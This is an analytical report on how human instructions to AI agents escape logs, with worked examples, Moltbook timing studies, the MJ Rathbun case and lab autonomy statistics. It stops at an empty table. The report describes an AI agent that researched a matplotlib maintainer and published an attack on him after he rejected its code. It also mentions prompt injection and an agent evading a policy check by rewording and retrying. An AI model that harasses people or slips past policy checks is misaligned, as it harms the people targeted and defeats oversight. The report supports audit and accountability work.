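# Unrecorded human steering of AI systems: how instructions escape the log, what that does to accountability, and how to record them

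## Human steering of AI systems and what logs record

Human steering of an AI system is any human act that changes what the system does, such as an instruction, correction, approval, edit or stop. Much of it is typed text, which software stores easily. But people also steer by messaging whoever runs the system, speaking on a call, or editing a file, and a log built to record the system's activity often omits these acts. Someone who later reads the log to find out what caused a result, or who is responsible for a mistake, can see what the system did but only part of what people told it to do.

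The problem is most serious with *agents*, AI models that pursue a task over many steps by calling tools such as a terminal, a browser or a code editor. An agent may work for hours, changing files and sending messages while nobody watches, so the log becomes the main way to find out what happened.

A model needs software around it to feed it context, run its tool calls and store its session. Engineers call this software the *harness*. According to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, people who evaluate an agent are evaluating the harness and the model together. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) uses the word more broadly, to include permissions, memory, checks and recovery.

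The *transcript* is the stored sequence of messages, tool calls and results in an agent's session. Anthropic's guide defines it as the complete record of one attempt at a task, but it includes only what passed through the harness. It would not include, for example, a conversation between two people next to the machine. An *action log* records what the agent did, but not necessarily who asked for it. *Out-of-band steering* is steering through a channel that the log does not cover.

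*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) defines an intervention as a temporary change to an automated process, after which the system resumes, and calls a lasting change reconfiguration. In this report, steering is broader and covers both, since an investigator needs to know about both. People can also steer a system through unusual channels. In one of Herrmann's examples, a driver worried that her self-parking car will hit a tree stands between them, so that the sensors detect an obstacle and the car turns sooner. Herrmann remarks that it would help if the car recognised this as a human intervention. If it doesn't, its log will record an obstacle but not that the driver was giving an instruction.

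### One day, five human inputs

Suppose a company wants to remove duplicate documents from a small language model's training data. Ruth leads the project and decides its aims. Imre operates an AI agent that spends a day comparing methods. The agent's harness logs typed prompts, tool calls with their results, and approvals. It also loads an instruction file, a page of standing notes, into the agent's context, but does not log the file's contents.

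| Time | What a person does | How it reaches the agent | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Imre types a prompt: compare four methods on three text collections and rank them by accuracy | Directly | The prompt, under Imre's name |
| 10:30 | Imre clicks to approve the rental of extra computers | Directly | The request and the approval |
| 12:10 | Ruth sends Imre a private chat message: drop the news collection, its licence has lapsed | Imre moves the folder out of the agent's reach | A failed attempt to open the folder, then work on the other two collections |
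| 14:00 | Ruth says on a call that cost now matters more than accuracy | Imre rewrites the entry in the team's task tracker, which the agent reads before each round | A tracker entry with a new ranking rule, as the result of a tool call |
| 15:45 | Imre adds a line to the instruction file: leave crashed runs out of the results table | The harness reloads the file | A results table without crashed runs |

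A month later, the recommended method turns out to fail often, and an investigator opens the log. She finds that the agent lost access to a third of its material and carried on, then replaced the objective in its only prompt with one from a document. That looks like an agent drifting from its goal, or like prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text to redirect an agent that reads it. Worst of all, the agent seems to have hidden its own failures. The log doesn't mention Ruth, who made two of the decisions.

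The investigator is wrong about all of this, even though every entry in the log is true, because the log records the effects of three human inputs but not the inputs themselves. She may find Imre's name in the tracker's own edit history, if she thinks to look there, but she will not find Ruth's.

The log in the example resembles those of real products. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, a help page for companies that want to export activity from its Cowork agent, lists prompts, tool calls, file access and human approval decisions among the recorded events. According to Anthropic's reference page, each tool decision is logged with its source, so a reader can tell whether a user made the choice or a setting applied it automatically. Other tools may record approvals less well. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that approvals are often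 missing from agent records or only weakly represented.

By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, logs the length of a typed prompt but not its words, so the investigator might know that Imre typed something at 09:00 but not that he asked for accuracy. According to the same documentation, a "user prompt" event also occurs on turns that the software starts itself, so the label alone does not prove that a person typed anything.

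The software also gives each prompt an identifier, which it attaches to every event that follows until the next prompt. This helps reconstruct what one request set off. But Imre typed only one prompt, at 09:00. In a log of this design, unless the software started a new turn of its own, the missing collection, the new ranking rule and the trimmed table would all carry that prompt's identifier, including the work that Ruth redirected.

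### Recorded and authorised are separate questions

Whether a log records an act of steering is independent of whether the person had the right to perform it. Nobody in the example acted improperly, even though entries are missing. Ruth had the authority to drop a collection and change the objective, and Imre had the authority to maintain the instruction file.

| | In the log | Not in the log |
|---|---|---|
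| **Authorised** | Imre's typed prompt; Imre's approval click | Ruth's chat message; Ruth's spoken remark; Imre's edit to the instruction file |
| **Not authorised** | A colleague borrows the open session and types a request that Ruth has forbidden | An outsider to the project edits the instruction file to favour a method he invented, and tells nobody |

Some steering is unauthorised, such as a 2025 change to the prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok that the company called unauthorised. But most unrecorded steering is probably more like Ruth's chat message. People give instructions in the chat because they already talk there, on a call because a remark takes five seconds, or in the instruction file because it is already open in the editor, and they don't think about the log.

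Products can create the same gap for the same reason. Anthropic lets teams summon its agent from a channel in Slack, the workplace chat service. The agent works under an identity that the whole organisation shares, which makes it easy to use in a group but leaves the caller's name out of the log. Anthropic therefore warns administrators not to rely on the log's user fields to identify the caller, even though everyone in the channel could see who it was.

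The view that most unrecorded steering is innocent rests on a judgement about working habits, not on a count. The available counts cover recorded steering. In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar (2026) examined 45 real coding-agent sessions and found 2,336 human-to-agent episodes, about 52 per session, with 42% of the sessions spanning more than a day. People who return to an agent this often over this long have plenty of time to talk to each other about it in between. Session logs cannot show how often they do, or how often those conversations change the agent's work. Khan and Kumar describe coding tools' logs as vendor-specific and incomplete even as records of the sessions themselves.

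The investigator should therefore not assume that every gap in the log is concealment, because she would then accuse Ruth of hiding decisions that Ruth would readily have explained. She also should not assume that every gap was left for convenience, because the outsider who rigged the instruction file could then use that as his excuse.

### What accountability needs from a record

To hold someone accountable for Ruth's change of objective, an investigator needs to know who gave the instruction, what it was, when and on what authority they gave it, and what effect it had. A steering record is a structured log entry that contains these facts for one human intervention.

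An action log records effects and times well, and it often identifies the account that was logged in. It is poor evidence of who authorised an action, or of the involvement of anyone who never touched the keyboard. Shi and DiFranzo give the example of a tool history that shows an agent sent a message but not which user request authorised the recipient. They also insist that a log is only evidence. Accountability is a procedure in which someone must answer to a forum that can question, judge and require correction.

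Shi and DiFranzo looked for the same imbalance in 63 public artifacts about agents, of which 46 were research papers and the rest mostly documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. Monitoring or traces were clearly present in 37 of them, clear boundaries of authority in 17, and a clear checkpoint before a consequential action in 6. These figures are weak evidence of how common good records are in practice, because a single primary coder did the classification, the sample was chosen for its technical detail, and a company may have controls that it never describes in public. They do suggest that people who write about agents focus more on monitoring than on boundaries of authority or checkpoints.

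Nian and colleagues make the requirement more exact. A defensible audit, on their account, ends in a verdict with five parts:

*V* = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*)

Here *s* is the action under audit, *c* the context in which it happened, *ν* the finding on whether the action complied with a stated policy, *r* the responsible component or chain, and *σ* the guarantee that nobody has altered the evidence. Each part can fail while the others hold. In the paper's example, an agent queries customer records and then sends an email. The record contains both actions but omits that a policy check blocked a first version, that the agent tried again with different wording, and that a human approved the second attempt. Without those steps, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent complied from the start or got around the policy by retrying.

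They also prove a small result about policies that a machine could check. If a field needed to decide whether a policy was followed is missing from every recorded step that could bear on it, the question is undecidable. In Ruth and Imre's case, "No computer rental without prior approval" is decidable because the approval click is in the log. "Only the project lead may change the objective" is undecidable because no entry has a field for the person who changed it, and logging more tool calls would not add one.

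Common designs leave that field out. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, gives a sample audit event for one agent delegating work to another. It has twelve fields, including the time, the identities of the calling and receiving agents, the permissions used and the outcome, but no field for a human being. If another system stored the name of whoever started the job, an auditor could trace it through the workflow identifier, but that would not show who steered the job later. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to record more, including inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces. But Ruth's message was an input to Imre, so a developer could record everything on that list and still miss it.

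*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses "attribution gap" for a related problem, in which calls carry a valid credential but nobody can trace them to a task a human authorised. It cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the firm Strata in which 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments, and infers that accountability is absent in about three-quarters of deployments. That inference is too strong, because an organisation that can trace actions in nine environments out of ten also falls outside the 28%. Moreover, a sponsor is only someone who stands behind the agent, and may not have given the instruction it followed. In the example, the agent's actions can be traced to Imre and his 09:00 prompt, but neither was the source of the objective it pursued in the afternoon.

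Better analysis of the same log does not remove the difficulty. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) describes a method for tracing an agent's action back to the earlier messages and results that bear on it. According to its ethics statement, the resulting chains describe evidence in the observable history and do not assign responsibility to individuals. Even a perfect method of this kind could trace Ruth's change of objective only as far as the tracker entry.

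### The responsibility gap is a different problem

Philosophers have long discussed a "responsibility gap" in connection with machines, but this is a different problem from Ruth's absence from the log. The term comes from Matthias (2004), *The responsibility gap*, which bases its argument on control. We can fairly hold a person responsible only if she knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among alternatives. The operator of an ordinary machine generally meets these conditions. She can learn from the manual what the machine will do, so she controls it and is responsible for it. If the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible instead.

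Machines that learn do not fit this arrangement, because their rules change in use. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that steers using stored pictures of terrain it has crossed and estimates of how hard each crossing was. It falls into a hole, though the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable and correctly implemented, and that the vehicle acted on experience it gathered after landing. In another example, a learning elevator leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at a financial cost. Matthias allows that the manufacturer might be to blame for selling such elevators without a proper warning, but not for this particular wait, which it could not predict or prevent. He concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to bear responsibility for them.

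In these cases, an investigator who had every picture the vehicle stored and every command from Earth would still find nobody to blame. In the case of Ruth and Imre, she lacks facts that would settle the matter, because Ruth knew about the licence, had alternatives and made a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* mentions both difficulties in one passage. People expect an account of what happened when something goes wrong, which is harder to give for more complex systems, and Matthias worries that human control is shrinking. Better records help with missing evidence, but they do not create human control where there was none.

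The evidence gap can, however, be mistaken for a responsibility gap of the kind Matthias describes. An investigator who finds no human instruction to leave out the crashed runs may conclude that the agent learned to conceal failures in a way nobody could have foreseen, and that nobody is therefore at fault. She would not make this mistake if she saw Imre's line in the instruction file. Anyone who claims that a real agent has created a responsibility gap must first rule out that a person asked for what it did, and an action log alone is seldom enough to do so.

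## Telling a human's decision from an agent's when instructions are missing

The investigator in Ruth and Imre's case at least had the agent's log. Outsiders usually have only what an agent published, and in two cases in early 2026 they tried to work out from that alone what a person had decided. One involved thousands of accounts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and the other involved a single agent that attacked a software developer by name. Much of the evidence in both cases came from timing.

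### Moltbook and the heartbeat

Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, is a discussion site like Reddit, except that AI agents are supposed to do the posting. Many of them use OpenClaw, an open-source framework that runs on the owner's computer and keeps an agent's personality, memory and schedule in editable text files. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) describes OpenClaw's *heartbeat*, a scheduler that wakes the agent at fixed intervals to work through a checklist. An agent that joins Moltbook adds the site to that checklist. Each time it wakes, it fetches a list of steps from Moltbook's server, reads the feed, sometimes comments or posts, and then stays idle until the next heartbeat.

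Within days, posts in which agents claimed to be conscious, founded a religion and declared humanity obsolete had drawn worldwide attention. Some readers took them as signs of emerging machine minds, while others suspected that people were behind them. The suspicion was reasonable because, as *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) points out, a person can get past the site's check for agents and post through an agent's account with a script.

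Ning Li looked for these people in the timestamps, in a study that Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, later answered. The idea is that an agent woken by a schedule posts at even intervals, whereas a person prompts an agent whenever she has the time and the inclination. Li measured evenness with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by their mean:

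CoV = *s* / *m*

If the gaps between an account's posts are 4, 4, 4 and 4 hours, the standard deviation is 0 and so is the coefficient of variation. If they are 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, the mean is still 4, but the sample standard deviation is 6 and the coefficient is 1.5. Because the coefficient is a ratio, an agent that posts every 30 minutes and one that posts every 4 hours can both score 0.

Li collected 226,938 posts from 55,932 agents over fourteen days. The calculation leaves out comments, which agents often write in reaction to others, and covers only the 9,838 accounts (17.6%) with at least five posts.

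| Coefficient of variation | Li's reading | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Ambiguous | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% |

Li also traced six themes that had made headlines, each to the first account that used the relevant keywords. In the study's summary, four themes began with irregular accounts, one with an ambiguous account and one with the platform itself. The four include talk of consciousness, cryptocurrency promotion and "Crustafarianism", a mock religion about crustaceans and moulting. The ambiguous account, which scored 0.881, posted the first anti-human manifesto. The theme from the platform was "my human", a phrase for an agent's owner that echoes Moltbook's own suggestions about what to post. A breakdown based on the first ten days of data puts only three themes in the irregular group,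 because the first accounts to write "my human" and to discuss a secret language had posted too rarely to classify.

None of the six began with an account that Li considers autonomous. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only 15.3% of the 9,838 accounts are in the autonomous band, and six accounts drawn at random would have a 37% chance of including none of them (0.847⁶). A score also describes an account's whole history, not one post, so an agent whose owner prompts it every afternoon might still have founded its religion during a scheduled heartbeat.

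### Why rhythm is a poor guide to who decided

Li's inference works only if agents post at regular intervals when people leave them alone and people who steer agents disrupt that rhythm, but both assumptions are often false.

A heartbeat wakes an agent but does not oblige it to post. Suppose that an agent posts at each heartbeat with probability *p*, regardless of what it did before. The mean gap is then 1/*p* heartbeats and the standard deviation is √(1 − *p*)/*p*, so

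CoV = √(1 − *p*)

An agent that posts at half of its heartbeats will tend towards a score of 0.71, which is in the ambiguous band. To stay below 0.5, it has to post at more than three-quarters of them. Interruptions raise the score further. If an agent posts every hour from 09:00 to 20:00 and then stops because its owner closes the laptop for the night, it scores about 1.7, well inside the human-influenced band, even though nobody has given it any instructions.

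Automated agents have interruptions too. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes agents that the researchers themselves put on Moltbook, so they were certainly automated. The researchers scheduled a session every 20 minutes for a week, or 504 per agent, but got about 400. When sessions ran into server or rate limits, the researchers restarted them by hand, sometimes at a different frequency. This human involvement would show up in the timing, but it had nothing to do with what the agents wrote.

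Zerhoudi and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same statistic. They found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents still running at the end of a 40-day period, and read it as a sign of automation. These agents acted in rapid bursts and then went quiet. The busiest made 58,995 posts and comments with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which no person could manage by hand. The two studies measured slightly different things, since Zerhoudi and colleagues counted comments and Li discarded gaps of less than a second. Still, if a person at a keyboard and a script that sends posts in batches both produce an uneven rhythm, we cannot tell them apart by unevenness alone.

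The second assumption fails because people can steer an agent without disturbing its schedule. 10a Labs stresses that people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, tone and posting rules. An owner could add a line telling the agent to preach hostility toward humans, then leave the agent alone for a week. The agent would post hostile messages while keeping a perfectly regular heartbeat, so Li's method would classify it as autonomous.

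Moltbook's staff could steer many agents at once because each agent fetched its checklist from their server. Zerhoudi and colleagues identified six changes to the platform's instructions during the 40 days. Agents ignored the advice to upvote good posts until it became an explicit step in the checklist. Someone at Moltbook decided to make it a step, but an outsider who looked only at one agent's timestamps could not discover this.

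Li concedes that an operator could imitate a heartbeat by scheduling prompts. The study's most convincing example of human control involves machine-like timing. In the first ten days, four accounts wrote 32% of all comments, almost all of them on 5 February. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li infers that one person was running all four with a script, which seems right. But this means Li takes precise timing as evidence of human control in this case and as evidence against it in the main analysis.

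Lewis argues, more defensibly, that regular timing can settle whether an account is automated, while irregular timing is only evidence of a person. Very short gaps between comments can also settle it. Lewis found that an agent called Dominus had posted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. Nobody could have typed it that quickly, though a script could have posted text that someone had written earlier. Lewis holds that machine signatures of this kind can rule out human puppeteering, but they only rule out a person typing each comment live. A person could still have told the agent what to talk about, since that takes one message and can happen hours before.

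Timing might work better in combination with other signs. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) considers the daily pattern of an account's activity and the uniformity of its text as well as the variation in its gaps. Li tried something similar, using a language model to score posts for signs of human prompting and sorting the owners' accounts on X by type. Both measures were almost unrelated to timing, each with a Cramér's V of 0.04 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (a perfect match). Li attributes this to the signals capturing different aspects of human involvement. That may be true, but the result would be the same if one of them did not capture human involvement at all.

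### The shutdown as a test

The study's main validation therefore comes from an unplanned outage. On 31 January, after researchers at the security firm Wiz discovered that anyone could read Moltbook's database, the platform went offline for about 44 hours and reset every agent's login token. Li reports that human-influenced agents came back first, making up 87.7% of the early returners, and treats this as a natural experiment that confirms the classification.

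No agent could come back by itself after the reset. Its owner had to restore access by hand, whether the agent ran on a strict schedule or the owner prompted it all day. The order in which agents returned therefore depends on how soon their owners noticed the problem and dealt with it. Attentive owners may also prompt their agents more, but this makes the order of return only indirect evidence of who decided what the agents posted.

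The shutdown may also have caused some of the irregularity that it supposedly confirms. Any agent that returned afterward has a gap of about 44 hours between posts. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for fourteen days, apart from the shutdown, would have 73 gaps of 4 hours and one of 44. The mean is 4.54 hours, the standard deviation is 4.65, and the coefficient is 1.02, so a perfectly regular agent counts as human-influenced. An agent with nine gaps of 4 hours and one of 44 scores 1.58. Li describes a filter for gaps under a second but no adjustment for the shutdown. If the long gap stayed in, many returning agents would have counted as human-influenced whether or not anyone was prompting them.

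The size of the effect is also unclear. Li compares the 87.7% with an overall human-influenced share of 36.9%, although the headline figure is 54.8%. The lower figure matches an earlier stage of the analysis, when 2,877 of 7,807 accounts were above 1.0. That stage covered ten days and included accounts with as few as three posts. The gap between early returners and everyone else is 51 percentage points with the older baseline and 33 with the newer one, but neither comparison is fair unless both percentages cover the same days and use the same minimum number of posts.

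The discrepancy also shows that the estimate is unstable. A few more days of data and a stricter minimum moved the human-influenced share by 18 points. When Li repeated the calculation over shifting time windows, the autonomous share ranged from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% after it. I doubt the real balance between human and machine decisions changed that much in under two weeks.

The dates of the outage are also doubtful. Li writes that the platform went down at 17:35 UTC on 31 January and returned at 13:25 on 3 February, which is almost 68 hours, not 44. A return on 2 February would fit the 44 hours, Li's count of 101 comments by the four scripted accounts on that day, and the spike in activity that Zerhoudi and colleagues found on the same date. If the analysis used 3 February, it put the first day of returns, on which the experiment depends, in the wrong period. Li warns that errors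 may remain because the study took less than three weeks and relied heavily on AI tools.

Li may still be right that people were behind much of what made Moltbook famous, but the study does not show how much, and its percentages should not serve as estimates of human authorship. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), a later study of the platform, is more careful. It did not verify that the accounts were non-human, so it limits its findings to text that its coding scheme flags as agent-like.

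### The agent that attacked a maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a mainstream Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun, citing a rule that contributions must come from people. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373*, the agent researched him and published a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused him of bias and "gatekeeping".

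Shambaugh did not know who ran the agent or what that person had told it to do, but he could see its public activity on GitHub, the site where it submitted its code. A reader, Robert Lehmann, showed him how to chart that activity. In the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh reports that the agent worked in one 59-hour block, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, at regular intervals day and night. It published the attack 8 hours in. He considered this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time.

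The account's two and a half days of continuous activity are good evidence that a person wasn't operating it by hand, since she would have had to stay awake throughout. But someone could still have directed the agent, because sending an instruction takes only a few seconds. Shambaugh wrote that someone might have started the session with orders to hit back at anyone who got in the way, or that the behaviour might have developed from harmless instructions as the agent edited its own goals.

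He also examined the times of day when the agent was active. He concluded that the pattern probably reflected the habits of American users, because much of the agent's activity was a response to other people. This makes it harder to recognise human posters on Moltbook by their daily rhythm, since an agent that answers people will also be busiest when those people are awake.

The agent could not settle the matter either. It wrote in a comment that it had received guidance not to waste effort arguing with maintainers, but only after the attack. In the same comment, it named its own account as the party that had deployed it. Shambaugh thought the comment was confused and gave it little weight.

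### The operator's account

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine, and the operator had told it to set up its own scheduled jobs for finding projects, proposing fixes and checking for mentions. The operator had also switched between models from several companies so that none of them could see everything the agent did. Each company's records are therefore likely to be missing some of the instructions.

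Shambaugh quotes the operator's statement at length in a later post, which is also in the AI Incident Database. The operator claims to have sent only short messages, and to have usually replied "you respond, dont ask me" when told of a comment on the agent's code. The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and says that when the agent reported the criticism that followed, they told it only to act more professionally.

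An important sentence in the operator's statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The surrounding sentences suggest that the operator meant to deny this, so a "not" is probably missing. Our best evidence about what the operator said to the agent is therefore an anonymous statement that readers have to correct before it makes sense.

Even if we accept the corrected version, the operator still steered the agent, because "you respond, dont ask me" instructs it to use more of its own discretion. It would matter a great deal whether the operator sent that message in reply to news of Shambaugh's rejection, a few hours before the attack, but we can't tell from the word "usually".

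The operator also released the agent's SOUL.md, a file of plain-English personality instructions that OpenClaw loads each time the agent starts. It calls the agent a "scientific programming God" and tells it to have strong opinions and not to stand down. It also invites the agent to rewrite the file. The operator could not say when the lines about not standing down and championing free speech had appeared, so we don't know whether the operator or the agent wrote them. Shambaugh notes that some lines contain very human spelling mistakes while others read like AI writing. This is some evidence of who wrote what, but weaker evidence than a dated history of the file, which he had requested before the operator came forward.

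Shambaugh gives his own odds:

| What happened | Shambaugh's odds |
|---|---|
| The agent wrote the attack without instruction, review or approval | 75% |
| The operator told it to, or saw the attack coming and approved it | 20% |
| A person wrote the post or prompted it in an ordinary chat, and there was no agent | 5% |

His evidence is that the agent produced long, heavily researched posts faster than a person could have, with obvious factual errors and the stylistic habits of AI text. The apostrophes in its posts also differ from those in the operator's statement. But most of this concerns who wrote the text, so it counts against the 5% scenario and hardly distinguishes the other two, since an agent told to attack would also write quickly and in the style of an AI.

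Shambaugh has to choose between the 75% and the 20% mainly from the operator's word, a file the operator supplied, and guesses about motive. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which does not look like trolling. But the operator waited six days to come forward, let the agent run in the meantime, and could have messaged it at any point during the 59 hours. Shambaugh notes that he has no activity logs beyond GitHub. His odds seem sensible to me, but they depend more on his judgement of an anonymous person's honesty than on the data.

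For the 5% scenario, he cites an estimate that humans masquerading as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, and adds that it is unclear whether this means prompting an agent or something more manual. The figure appears to be Li's, which is the share of classifiable accounts, not of activity, that Li labelled human-influenced. Li applied that label to accounts with uneven post timing, whoever wrote the posts. The figure is therefore very weak evidence of how often people pretend to be agents.

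Shambaugh argues in a later post that the exact scenario does not matter much, because targeted harassment is now easy and hard to trace either way. That is a fair warning to the public, but the scenario matters more when we judge the operator. Someone who orders an attack on a named person has done something worse than someone who sets up a belligerent agent and stops paying attention, even if the second person is also to blame for leaving it running for six days after the attack.

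### What outside evidence can replace

In one hypothetical version of the night of the attack, the agent reports the rejection and the operator replies "respond how you want". In another, the operator tells it to write a post attacking Shambaugh. If the agent then does the same research and publishes the same post at the same time in both versions, the GitHub data are identical, and no analysis of them can show which instruction the operator gave.

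Outside evidence can still rule out some explanations and expose some lies. It can show that nobody typed a comment by hand, or that one script was running four accounts. It could also help check an instruction record, if one existed. If MJ Rathbun's operator produced a message from Wednesday morning ordering the agent to stop all work, two more days of regular activity on GitHub would give us reason to doubt that the message was genuine, or at least that the agent had received it.

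When different instructions would have led to the same output, outside evidence cannot show how the instruction was worded, who gave it, or with what authority. The operator says the messages were five to ten words long. A dated copy of them and the history of SOUL.md would fit on a few pages. With those, Shambaugh could probably have settled in an afternoon whether the decision was the operator's or the agent's, if someone other than the operator could vouch that nothing was missing.

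## How unrecorded help distorts measures of AI autonomy

Shambaugh wanted to know how much a single agent had decided for itself. AI companies now ask the same question about the thousands of agents that write code and run experiments in their own research, and they publish the answers as percentages. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) justifies using internal evidence on the grounds that public benchmarks show what models can do, but not how much they speed up AI development. But internal evidence can mislead when a person helps an agent and no record shows it, because the agent gets credit for the person's work.

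### What the laboratories count

Anthropic rates its research work on a six-level automation scale proposed by researchers at Epoch AI, a research institute. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes the scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, "AI collaborates", agents do large pieces of the work under close direction, while people make the decisions and fit the pieces together. At AL4, "AI leads", agents complete most of a task from a high-level request, while people supervise, correct the course and approve the output.

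In August 2026, Anthropic classified 26% of its AI research and development as "AI leads", up from less than 1% in February. It classified more than 90% as "AI collaborates" or above, and none of the measured work as fully autonomous. Pistillo and colleagues, writing in November, still cite the August figure.

AL4 allows for corrections, so the 26% can include work in which someone intervened. The definition does not say how many corrections bring a task down to AL3, so the rater has to judge, and Anthropic notes that it used its own models as raters. A model that read only Ruth and Imre's log could make the investigator's mistake and give the agent too high a level. Outsiders cannot look for such cases because, as Pistillo and colleagues point out, Anthropic has published only aggregate shares.

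Anthropic has described a similar method in a separate study of how people use Claude Code. A model read each session's transcript and labelled it by type of work, and the researchers compared the labels with automatically recorded data. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code showed code changes in that data. This comparison is a good check on what the agent did, but not on whether a person helped.

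Other researchers might label the same work differently. The survey *AutoResearch AI* (2026) has five levels, L0 to L4. At L2, where it places current research systems, AI executes the work and people verify it. At L3, AI leads, and ordinary progress no longer depends on routine human checks. If an agent completes a task from a high-level request and a person then checks and approves it, the task could therefore be "AI leads" on Anthropic's scale and "human-verified" on the survey's. A reader can't tell from either label how often the person stepped in.

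OpenAI's September 2026 post *Research acceleration* reports that, over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. An automated classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. The data cover most of its researchers' use of coding agents.

The post does not define "intervention" or identify the records behind the count. Readers can't tell whether clicking to approve a command counts, or whether the classifier could detect an edit to an instruction file. The initial request presumably does not count, since otherwise every task would have had an intervention.

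OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), has newer success rates:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The update describes the shorter tasks as ones that agents complete "on their own". TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports this as meaning without human intervention. That may be correct, but the headline figures don't settle it, and OpenAI's September success rates included tasks in which people had intervened. If the November rates do too, and over half of the longer successes still involved help, then agents completed fewer than 17.5% of the longer tasks unaided, compared with the headline rate of 35%.

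The rates also depend on which tasks researchers delegate. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. If researchers delegate more monitoring, the overall rate will rise even if the agents haven't improved. OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks may have changed, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

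### What missing interventions do to the figures

A simple model shows how much an incomplete log could matter. Suppose the number of interventions in a task follows a Poisson distribution with mean *λ*, the standard distribution for events that occur independently at a constant average rate. A share *e*^(−*λ*) of tasks then have no interventions. Suppose also that the log records each intervention with probability *c*, its *capture rate*.

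A task with *n* interventions will look unaided if the log misses all of them, which has probability (1 − *c*)ⁿ. Averaging this over the Poisson distribution gives the share of tasks that look unaided:

*e*^(−*λ*) × *e*^(*λ*(1 − *c*)) = *e*^(−*cλ*)

If people intervene an average of once per task and the log records half of those interventions, 61% of tasks will look unaided, but only 37% will be. About four in ten of the tasks that look unaided will have had help.

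The error depends on how much help a task needs. With the capture rate still at one half:

| Average interventions per task | Really unaided | Look unaided in the log | Overstated by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 78% | 1.3 |
| 1 | 37% | 61% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 14% | 37% | 2.7 |
| 3 | 5% | 22% | 4.5 |

Long tasks usually need more human help, so the same gap in logging inflates measured autonomy by a larger factor on those tasks. They are also the tasks that most interest people who want to know how autonomous agents have become.

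Missing records can also create a false trend. Suppose tasks need one intervention on average all year, but the team gradually moves its discussions from the agent's prompt box to a chat channel, and the share of interventions that get logged falls from 90% to 50%. The share of tasks that look unaided will rise from 41% to 61%, although the true share has stayed at 37%. A team that improved its logging would see the share of seemingly unaided tasks fall, and might conclude that its agents had become less capable.

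On the same assumptions, we could correct the logged share of unaided tasks by raising it to the power 1/*c*, if we knew the capture rate *c*. OpenAI found that over half of successful long tasks involved an intervention. Fewer than half of those tasks were therefore unaided if its records included every intervention, and fewer than a quarter if they included only half of the interventions. OpenAI has not published a capture rate, and measuring one requires a separate test, such as sending known instructions through each channel and counting how many reach the log.

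These numbers are an illustration, not an estimate for any company. The model assumes that every task needs the same amount of help on average, that the log catches or misses each intervention independently, and that it contains no false ones. Real teams will break the first two assumptions, with opposite effects:

- If half of the tasks never need help and the other half need two interventions on average, 57% are really unaided and 68% look it. The gap shrinks from 24 percentage points to 12.
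- If people steer each task through a single channel, and the log covers the channel for only half of the tasks, it catches all of a task's interventions or none. In this case, 37% are really unaided and 68% look it, a gap of 32 points.

The second case is probably common, because people tend to keep using a channel once they start. It is also more likely when one person runs many agents. By mid-October, according to iXBT, over a tenth of OpenAI's researchers were running at least 16 agents at once. One edit to a shared instruction file could change 16 tasks, and if the log missed that edit, the records of all 16 would be incomplete.

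### Messages labelled "user" that no person wrote

A log can also contain false interventions, which make an agent look less autonomous than it was. Yad Konrad found a clear example in one of his own projects, in which a lead agent handed out work to other agents. The lead agent's transcript had 192 entries of type "user". But according to Konrad, in *Human-in-the-loop as local-minima escape*, he had typed only 40 of them as prompts:

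| Entries of type "user" | Number |
|---|---|
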